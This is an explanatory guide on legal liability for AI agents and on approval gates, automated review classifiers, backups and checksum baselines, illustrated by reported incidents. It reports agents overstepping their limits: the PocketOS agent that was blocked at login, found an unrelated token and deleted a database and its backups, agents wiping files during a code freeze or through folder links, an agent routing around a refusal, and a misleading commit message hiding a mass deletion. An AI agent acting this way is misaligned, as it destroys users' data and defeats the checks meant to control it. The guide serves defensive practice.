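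Vendors cannot exclude this liability by contract, so the $100 caps in their terms would not apply. A warning to check everything would not necessarily protect them from liability either, since a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard to show for prompt injection, which vendors describe on their own help pages.

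The Directive covers a narrow range of losses, though. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property used only for work or data used professionally. A family may have a claim against the vendor if an agent permanently deletes their photographs, but the charity has none under the Directive if the agent deletes the spreadsheet behind its charts. A leak of private details does not by itself justify a claim either, so the tenant would have to rely on data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data answerable for it, which for the case notes is the charity.

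### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act contains duties for organisations that use AI, and regulators can fine those that neglect them. Article 26 covers deployers of high-risk systems, which include systems that screen job applicants, score people for credit or decide who gets essential public benefits. A deployer has to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- give the job of overseeing the system to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
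- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and stop using it and inform the provider if it appears dangerous
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell employees before using such a system at work, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them

The duty to provide competent oversight requires more than a clause telling users to check the output. An employer would struggle to show that it had complied if the person it assigned lacked the time to do the job or the authority to stop the system. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

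These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. Under that agreement, deployers would have to comply with Article 26 from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Updating an annual report is not a high-risk use, so Article 26 would not cover the analyst's job even then. It might cover the charity if the charity used an agent to decide, on a council's behalf, who qualifies for housing support. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers under the Act.

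Under Article 50 of the Act, a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The rule does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. If the charity is in the EU and releases its report without a proper review, it may therefore have to label the report as AI-generated.

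The EU AI Act does not give an injured person a general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Outside product liability and data protection, claims for compensation mostly depend on each country's law.

### The position in Washington

The United States has no federal statute on who is liable for an AI agent's acts. As of autumn 2026, the White House prefers to deal with harm through lawsuits rather than new regulation. That leaves judges to apply rules about employees, tools and defective goods to software that partly resembles each. It also means the charity would learn whether its checks were adequate only after a leak, and possibly only after years in court.

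In legislative recommendations published in March 2026, the administration also asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. This would not protect a user or deployer who broke the law.

Andrew Ferguson took a similar position at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, objecting to treating a tool as illegal because somebody might use it for fraud. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, after he had become chairman. Vendors still answer to the FTC for false claims about their own products. The agency ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 because it had not tested whether the product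 worked as well as a human lawyer.

Two bills that Congress has not passed would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, as long as the developers publish specified information about how the systems work. The professional would remain responsible for the advice.

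The disagreement is partly about who can prevent mistakes most easily. A doctor may notice that a dose is wrong for a particular patient, which favours the RISE Act's approach, but only the developer can correct a fault that affects every patient, which favours the approach of the AI LEAD Act. Many of an agent's mistakes involve both a product fault and a missed check.

### Who is likely to answer to whom

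The table shows the likely legal position under the rules now in force, including the new EU rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The result in a real case would depend on the country, the kind of loss and what each party knew.

| Party | To people harmed outside the contract | To the others in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Private user | Answers for careless use, for purchases the agent makes, and for breaking the terms of a website the user has agreed to | Bound by the vendor's terms, and may owe the vendor an indemnity |
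| Employee | May be liable for carelessness, but the claimant will usually pursue the employer | Answers to the employer, mainly through discipline; some laws limit what the employer can recover |
| Deploying company | Usually the first to pay: it answers for its staff's carelessness, for what it publishes and for personal data it controls | Can recover from the vendor only what the contract allows, often no more than a year's fees |
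| Vendor | In the EU, answers to individuals for injury and for damage to private property or data caused by a defect; in the US, may answer for negligence or a defective product, but courts have settled little | Owes customers what the contract promises, up to the cap, unless consumer law gives them more |

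## Approving an agent's actions while it works

A company that is likely to pay for an agent's mistakes has good reason to prevent them. Its first chance comes while the agent is working, because the program around the model can hold an action until someone approves it.

### Four levels of control

The closest control is to approve each action through a permission prompt.

Approving a plan takes less effort than answering 50 approval prompts. The agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the user accepts or rejects them before any work starts. But the plan can't cover steps the agent only later discovers it needs.

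In automated action review, a program allows or blocks each action in place of the user. Users can also skip approval altogether, which programmers call "YOLO mode".

A user can combine these approaches. The charity's analyst might approve a plan, let a review program check edits and keep approval prompts for emails. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, also had a "watch mode" that required the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email.

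Permission settings do not always work as their names suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated review that they could barely see or adjust. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its setting on "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings that the researchers could find, and it opened Gmail freely. Trying a setting on something harmless can reveal such problems before a user relies on it.

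### Which actions need a person

People tire of approving every action, but an agent that needs no approval can do permanent damage. The usual compromise is to sort actions by rule. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls this an approval gate. The software first checks a list of actions it must always block, then a list it may always allow, and a person decides about the rest.

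Huang and Zhou sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do, much as Dayos did with its IT requests. These are better guides than the type of action, since deleting the only copy of a spreadsheet matters far more than deleting a temporary file.

Whether an agent should need approval to read something is harder to decide. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that a read-only step may need no interruption, and *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific computing system that requires approval only for actions that change something. Letting the agent read without approval works for last year's annual report, but less well for case notes, which could end up in the new report.

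| Action in the charity's job | Can the charity undo it? | Damage if it is wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open last year's report | Nothing to undo | Little | Allow |
| Edit the new report, with the old version saved | Yes | Little before release | Allow |
| Open tenants' case notes | No, if details then leak | Serious | Block |
| Delete an original file | Only from a copy | Possibly serious | Block |
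| Post the report on the website | In part | Serious | Ask |
| Email the 40 partners | No | Serious | Ask |

People find it hard to settle such questions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what anyone had asked for.

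Some participants approved every action. Others saw only the ten actions a language model picked for them. The rest first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, for sending or publishing, for deletion and for access to private information.

People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and people helped by the model blocked 53.9%. Those who wrote rules blocked 39.6%, but the difference between them and the model-assisted group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

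Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, even though it feels cautious. In Yan's simulation, "never" would have stopped all unwanted access to private information without blocking anything the tasks required, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. The charity already knows that its annual report doesn't need the case notes, so it should block access to them rather than have the agent ask for permission.

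### How automated review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the review program in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without review. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead without review, because programmers can usually inspect them in the project's version history.

Most other actions, including commands and requests to outside services, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action is safe and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but removes the agent's commentary, so that its justifications can't influence the decision. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one then re-examines whatever the first flagged.

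When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

If the charity's 412 files were in one project folder, the exemption would let Claude Code edit any of them without the classifier checking the edit. A programmer could recover the old version from the project's history, but an office folder may not have one.

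In early tests, the program wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate of missed actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if the analyst says "tidy up the report", that request is related to deleting the earlier drafts but doesn't authorise the agent to delete them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that review programs that judge only the text of a command can also miss effects that depend on the files the command runs.

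Automated review is quickly becoming the normal way to run an agent. Anthropic announced that auto mode, which uses automated review, would be the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In late October, Anthropic began extending this default to most Claude apps on those plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan by version 2.1.283. An analyst who never opens the settings may therefore be relying on a review program without choosing it.

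OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, which was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested it.

### The August 2026 study

Anthropic based its decision partly on an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research firm recruited them for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring.

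Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

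Anthropic also reported that the program blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers stopped. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Program allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a person and the program had both checked every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person raises the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

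The testers were also less useful for catching the commands that the program missed. They stopped 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the program blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the program's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than six. Some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the program to recognize as harmful.

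The gain is small because the testers caught so little. A more careful person who caught half of those 116 commands would raise the total to about 94.5%.

### Evidence from real use

Anthropic found a similar pattern among users of Claude Code, who approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through without reading.

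The company also studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how much harm each session involved, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every level of severity the company tested.

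Anthropic also published two outside evaluations, one on prompt injection and one by Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm. In Apollo's tests, the program missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it gains when people let agents run for longer. It says teams and enterprises using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic's interest in the result doesn't make the figures wrong, but the company also chose the commands, the comparison and the measures of harm.

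The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Anthropic's own program allowed more than 99% of the ordinary actions in its early test, which isn't a sign of carelessness either. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because people may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design, while they have little reason to reject a prompt to list the files in a folder.

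The comparison of flagged sessions has a different weakness, because users chose their own mode. If people switch to manual approval for dangerous work, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even when the approval helps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

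Users in "manual" sessions may not have approved every action, either. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some of the harm in these sessions may therefore have come from actions that nobody saw.

The experiment avoids self-selection, because the testers and the program judged the same commands. But the testers had little reason to care, because they weren't working on their own projects and a mistake wouldn't have harmed them. Someone whose own database is at risk may read commands more carefully.

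The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent that oversteps usually does something that looks like a sensible part of the job. That could make real mistakes harder for both people and programs to catch, and the program did miss more of the 52 real cases than of the planted commands.

Even with these doubts, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to ignore. If the testers had stopped three times as many commands, they would still have stopped only about 41%. The study is good evidence that automated review works better than asking a person to answer a long series of routine prompts. It is much weaker evidence about a person who knows they are making a single important decision.

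### What independent studies find

Yan's experiment is useful because Anthropic did not run it. The model picked out all seven unwanted actions, along with three that the tasks required, and left the decision to people. The protection failed when they approved 46% of the unwanted actions.

Still, Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan's participants may also have approved some extra actions because they liked them. For example, 88% of those asked to approve each action allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

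People may approve too much because of approval fatigue, which sets in when prompts come so often that users stop reading them. Another possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

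What people have at stake in a task seems to affect automation bias a good deal. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. This supports the objection to Anthropic's choice of testers, although those testers were professionals.

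People also miss mistakes when they are trying to find them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to check programs an agent had written. Some programs contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal, and the participants knew those tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

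This study covered finished work rather than permission prompts, but the participants' behaviour is relevant to both. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, though often only by rerunning an example they had been given. After they saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for part of the rise. There were also signs that vigilance fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came between the two. Only six people were in that last group, so the difference may not hold in a larger sample.

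Careful reading doesn't help much if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. Prompts usually show a command rather than its effect on the files, so a request to run "setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains.

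### How software practitioners decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) examines how people who use agents at work handle permission requests. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then turned the main findings into a survey. It drew 115 usable responses, 107 of which covered the questions about permissions. About half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil.

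Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. Another described giving up on review when a deadline was three hours away.

About 77% of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access. Large majorities were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment or the limits of its access were clear.

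About 62% also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% ruled out access to email and other personal information, and 56% ruled out full control of the computer. Most of the charity's job stays within those limits, but opening the case notes would exceed them.

The researchers recommend that makers of agents have each prompt tell the user whether an action can be undone, and how. They also say that software that learns from past choices should not treat repeated approval as a preference, since the user may only have been tired or facing a deadline. Their third recommendation is to give users a way to reject an entire approach. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits.

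The study relies on participants' own accounts of what they do, and people tend to overrate their own diligence. The participants were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media. Someone can also read a prompt carefully and still fail to recognise the danger. The study is therefore better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how many harmful actions they stop.

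### When to approve by hand

Manual approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo and could do serious damage, as long as there are few enough to read properly. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that other people depend on. It warned in its earlier article that auto mode could not simply replace careful human review of such changes.

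The company gives that advice even though its testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Those testers met one strange prompt in a stream of routine ones, while a person about to change a live database knows to concentrate. None of these experiments measured how much better people do in that situation, so the case for manual approval there rests partly on common sense and on the chance that a person will catch some of what the program misses.

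The customers in Vorwerck's account make similar exceptions. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages because he doesn't want an agent to contact people on his behalf. Anthropic picked these customers, so they may not be typical, but it is sensible to require a person's approval before an agent messages someone.

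Users also have a legal reason to save their attention for these actions. A charity would struggle to show that it took reasonable care by producing a log of several hundred clicks on "approve".

For the annual report, the analyst should block the agent's access to the case notes before it starts, then read and approve its plan. If the charity has saved a copy of the folder, automated review can handle the routine steps, but not the post or the emails.

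Forty separate prompts for 40 emails would bring back approval fatigue. It would be better for the analyst to approve the mailing once, with the full list of addresses, the message and the attachment on the screen. If the prompt shows only a command, the analyst should refuse it until the command's effect is clear. If the analyst refuses because the report isn't ready to send, they need to tell the agent so, or it may look for another way to send it.

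## Preventing and finding unintended changes to files and data

Approving actions will not stop every mistake, so the analyst also needs to limit what the agent can damage and find out afterwards what it changed. Before the agent starts, the analyst gives it one folder, puts passwords and live systems out of its reach, makes and tests a backup, and records a baseline of the folder. When the agent finishes, the analyst compares the folder with the baseline and decides which changes to keep.

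### One working folder

Anthropic suggests giving Cowork a dedicated folder instead of broad access to the computer. That folder should hold copies, so the originals stay unchanged whatever the agent does. The annual report probably needs about a dozen of the charity's 412 files, and a folder with only those would be safest. But people often don't know beforehand which files a job will need, so in this example the analyst copies all 412 and blocks the agent from opening the case notes.

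An agent may not follow an instruction to stay in one folder, but an operating system or a sandbox (an isolated environment that a program can't write outside) can block actions outside that folder. According to an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), Claude Code deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac with a clean-up command that listed three project folders and then, by mistake, "~/", which stands for the user's entire home directory. An enforced limit would have blocked the last item, but an instruction would probably not have helped, because the error was a slip in the command.

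Limits built into a product can have gaps. Cowork normally reaches only the folders a user has connected, but when it works through the screen, it can change or delete files elsewhere using any app the user has approved. Cowork's safeguard against permanent deletion also doesn't stop an agent from saving a bad version of a file over a good one.

Links between folders cause trouble too. A link looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports losing about 240 GB of data. The user had earlier redirected Windows folders such as Downloads and Documents to a second drive, and had asked OpenAI's coding agent to move its work there. In another post there, a user reports giving the agent a folder called "00_DRAFTS" as a safe place to work, and says the agent moved up one level and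 deleted every folder whose name began with 0. Neither user's report establishes exactly what went wrong.

The analyst should therefore search the working folder for links before starting, and replace any it contains with ordinary copies of the linked files. On Windows, the command "dir /AL /S" lists the links.

### Passwords and live systems

An agent that can run commands can use any password or token it can read. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. Hiding passwords and tokens from the agent works better than telling it not to use them.

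In July 2025, an agent from Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing it. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The freeze failed because the agent still had access to make changes. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar loss by Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Claude Code to update a website.

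If a job requires live data, the agent can usually work on a copy or use a read-only account. If it has to make changes, it should get its own token, which works for one system and expires soon after the job. The charity's agent doesn't need the website password while it writes the report, so the analyst should withhold it until the report is ready to post.

### A backup the agent cannot touch

A backup should be somewhere the agent can't write, such as an external drive that the analyst unplugs or online storage with a separate login. A second copy in the working folder is a poor backup, because one mistaken command can delete both the copy and the original.

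A folder that synchronises with an online service may not be a backup, because the service copies changes, including deletions, to every connected device. Many services keep earlier versions for a limited time, so the analyst should find out how long that is and whether the agent could erase them.

The older the backup, the more work the charity could lose. If the charity backs up every Sunday and an agent destroys the folder on Friday, the staff lose everything they did that week. The best time to make a new backup is just before the agent starts.

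The analyst should then test the backup by restoring the files into an empty folder. A backup program can run every night without producing a usable copy, but people often skip this test because it seems like a waste of time when nothing has gone wrong. Agent developers should also test on data they don't need to keep. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an accident during a test of the protection itself.

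### Recording a baseline

The simplest useful baseline is a list of every file in the folder, with a checksum for each. A checksum is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and even a tiny edit changes the checksum completely. The checksum of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are 2^256 possible checksums (about 10^77), so two different files will almost certainly never share one by accident.

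File sizes and dates are less reliable than checksums for detecting changes. Changing 312 households to 321 in a plain text file leaves its size the same, and opening and saving a document can change its date without changing a word. Windows, macOS and Linux all include a tool for calculating checksums, and it takes seconds to run on 412 office documents.

The analyst should make the list without the agent's help, so that an agent that has misunderstood the folder can't repeat the mistake in the baseline. The analyst should also keep the list outside the working folder, where the agent can't edit it and it won't raise the file count to 413.

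The analyst can use the list to test the backup thoroughly. If all 412 restored files have the same checksums as the originals, the backup is complete. The list can't restore files, so the analyst needs both.

### Comparing before and after

After the run, the analyst makes a second list and matches it with the first by file name and folder. A file on both lists has changed only if its checksums differ. A file only on the first list is missing, and one only on the second is new. If a missing file and a new file have the same checksum, the agent has probably moved or renamed the file.

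Counting files is a much weaker check. The count can only reveal the difference between new files and deleted ones:

files after − files before = files created − files deleted

If the agent deletes one file and creates another, the total stays the same. Edits never affect it.

Programmers usually compare files with Git, a version-control program that stores snapshots of a project called commits. Its "status" command lists the files that differ from the latest commit, and its "diff" command shows the changed lines. A diff marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign:

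```
- In 2024-25 we housed 298 households.
+ In 2024-25 we housed 301 households.
```

Each method has gaps, so it's best to combine them.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File count | A change in the total | Edits, and deletions that new files offset |
| Checksum list | Which files are new, missing or changed | What changed inside them, and anything outside the listed folder |
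| Git status | New, missing and changed files since the last commit | Files that Git has instructions to ignore, and changes already committed |
| Git diff | The exact lines that changed | New files that Git doesn't yet track, and most detail in PDFs, images and office documents |

Untracked and ignored files need particular care because Git has no earlier version to compare them with. Git status lists untracked files as new and normally doesn't list ignored files at all. Programmers often tell Git to ignore large data files and files with passwords, so an agent can delete something important that Git can neither report nor restore.

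Git status can also show no changes because the agent has already committed them. The analyst should compare the files with the commit made before the job, not with the latest one. A programmer who blogs at spikelab had set up Claude Code to commit its work automatically. Ten sessions were sharing one project when Git's record of which files to include became corrupted. The next commit removed 876 files from Git's tracking, although they were still on the disk. A model described this commit as "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files", which made the accident look like routine tidying.

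The programmer restored everything from the previous commit and added a rule to block any automatic commit that would remove more than ten files if removals also outnumber additions. This is a simple way to prevent mass deletion, but it would not prevent the loss of one important spreadsheet.

Office documents need other tools. A Word file is a compressed package, so a line-by-line comparison of the raw file is unreadable, and saving the file again can change its checksum even if the text stays the same. Word has a built-in feature for comparing two versions of a document. For spreadsheets, the analyst needs to compare formulas as well as values, because a cell looks the same after its formula is replaced with the number it produced.

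Some checksum tools follow links and others skip them. If the tool skips them, the agent could alter hundreds of files through a link without changing the checksum list.

### Databases and other things outside the folder

A database usually runs on a server, so comparing versions of the working folder will not show changes to the database. Comparing two exports of the database can help, but the differences may include changes other people made while the agent was working. That is another reason to give the agent a copy.

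If the agent has to change the live database, an administrator should make a backup first and run the change as a transaction, a group of changes that the database can cancel together until someone confirms them. For example, if the administrator sees from the row count that a command meant to correct 12 addresses changed 12,000 rows, they can cancel it before anyone loses data.

An agent can also leave copies of data behind. *Cleaning Up After Claude Worktrees* (Owain.Codes, 2026) describes a setup that copied a website's database for each of the agent's temporary work folders. The author expected the copies to disappear when he archived the chats, but archiving did not trigger the clean-up. A reader noticed that his server was filling up with them. The work folders had gone, so checking them would not have revealed the copies. If the charity used a similar setup with a database of tenants,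 it could end up with several forgotten copies of personal data.

Documents in online apps, computer settings and installed programs also need separate checks. Most online apps have a version history or an activity log. If an agent worked through the screen, the analyst may have to check every app it opened, which is a good reason not to use that method for jobs that only involve files.

### What the analyst finds in the charity's folder

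An unchanged file count can be a sign of a problem. For example, a folder might hold 412 files both before and after an agent finishes the annual report. If the agent was supposed to add a PDF, there should be 413. Comparing checksums from before and after the work helps show which files were added, removed or changed.

| | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged files | 409 | 406 |
| Changed files | 3 | 5 |
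| Deleted files | 0 | 1 |
| Created files | 1 | 1 |
| Total after the job | 413 | 412 |

The analyst now has seven files to examine instead of 412. Before touching any of them, the analyst stops the agent and copies the folder as it stands, in case someone later needs to see what the agent did. Asking the agent to repair the damage now could add more changes before anyone understands the first ones.

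The missing file is a spreadsheet called "tenancy figures (2)", and the agent's log shows that the agent deleted it as a duplicate. In the baseline, the spreadsheet had a different checksum from "tenancy figures", so the two files were not identical. The analyst restores the deleted file from the backup and finds that it contains the finance officer's corrections.

The analyst expected three of the five files to have changed: the report, the spreadsheet behind its charts and the list of publications. The other two are last year's report and a budget. In last year's report, the agent changed 298 households to 301 to match a comparison in the new report. The budget has the same values and formulas as before, but the spreadsheet program saved it again when the agent opened it to look up a figure.

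The analyst restores both files. The budget probably didn't need restoring, but checking that a change is harmless can take longer than undoing it. Restoring last year's report is much more important because the analyst will use it to check the new one. If the altered version had stayed, both reports would have shown 301, hiding the discrepancy. The analyst makes a note to find out which number is right.

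The analyst also needs to read the three expected files, because an agent can make an unwanted change in a file it was supposed to edit. In the chart spreadsheet, the agent has replaced the formula for total spending with a typed number. The number is correct today, but it won't update if someone corrects one of the items. The analyst puts the formula back.

In the final comparison, 409 of the 413 files are unchanged, three have changed and one is new. The analyst saves this list as the baseline for the remaining checks. After those checks, the analyst needs to copy only the four new or changed files into the charity's own folder, so any unwanted change the analyst missed in another file would stay in the working copy.

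If the comparison had found 200 unexpected changes, throwing the working copy away would have been quicker and safer. The analyst could then have started again with fewer files and a narrower task.

### Four reported losses

Reports of agents deleting data have become common. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, mentions two from July 2026 alone. One user blamed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deleting a production database, and another blamed it for deleting nearly all the files on a Mac.

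Such reports don't show how often agents change things outside their task, because people seldom post about jobs that went well. The 290 cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* and Anthropic's figures from flagged sessions can't show this either. Small unwanted edits are probably more common than mass deletions, since many users have no record of the earlier state to compare against and would never notice them.

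The reports are more useful for working out which precautions matter. These four from 2026 differ in their causes and in how much data people could recover.

| Loss | Likely cause | Most useful precaution | What was recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,218 project files, September | A clean-up script followed links into live files | Searching for links, with a backup on another machine | Not the project's Git history |
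| PocketOS's database, April | The agent used a token that could delete live storage | A token with narrow powers, and a separate backup | An old copy at first, and reportedly the newer data later |
| The edit of a television series, October | Disputed, but the backup failed | Testing the backup | The raw footage, but not the edit |
| A professor's notes and syllabus, November | Unknown | Working on a copy | Everything |

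#### The 48,000 files

A developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analysed historical prices of stock options. One step was to rebuild a test environment containing Windows junctions, which link folders. The agent wrote a clean-up script that did not recognise the junctions as links, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the deletion went through the junctions into the live project.

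The developer had apparently told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) quotes that instruction but notes that nobody has independently verified the account. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* traces the figures to one Reddit post that is no longer online, so the story rests on one person's report.

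If the account is accurate, the instruction was clear and the agent may have tried to follow it, but the test copy still contained links to the originals. A search for links would have revealed them. Permission prompts might not have, because a command to clean up a test folder sounds reasonable. Watching the agent wouldn't have helped much either, because it deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds.

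The deletion also damaged the project's Git history, which the developer kept on the same machine. Git protects against bad edits, but it stores its history as files, normally inside the project folder. Other developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote copy. A checksum list would have identified every missing file but could not have restored them.

#### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in a first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups with one request to Railway, the company that hosted them. A volume is a unit of online storage, much like a disk.

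The agent was doing a routine task when a login problem stopped it. It searched for another way in and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. In a passage that The Daily WTF quotes, Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew the token could also delete storage, and that they would never have stored it in that file if they had known.

Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames PocketOS's decision to give an agent access to production code. In Crane's account, the decision looks less deliberate because PocketOS didn't realise how much access the token gave. Both companies can fairly be criticised, PocketOS for leaving a token where the agent could read it and Railway for issuing one with far more power than its purpose required. Crane also complains that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume destroyed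 both.

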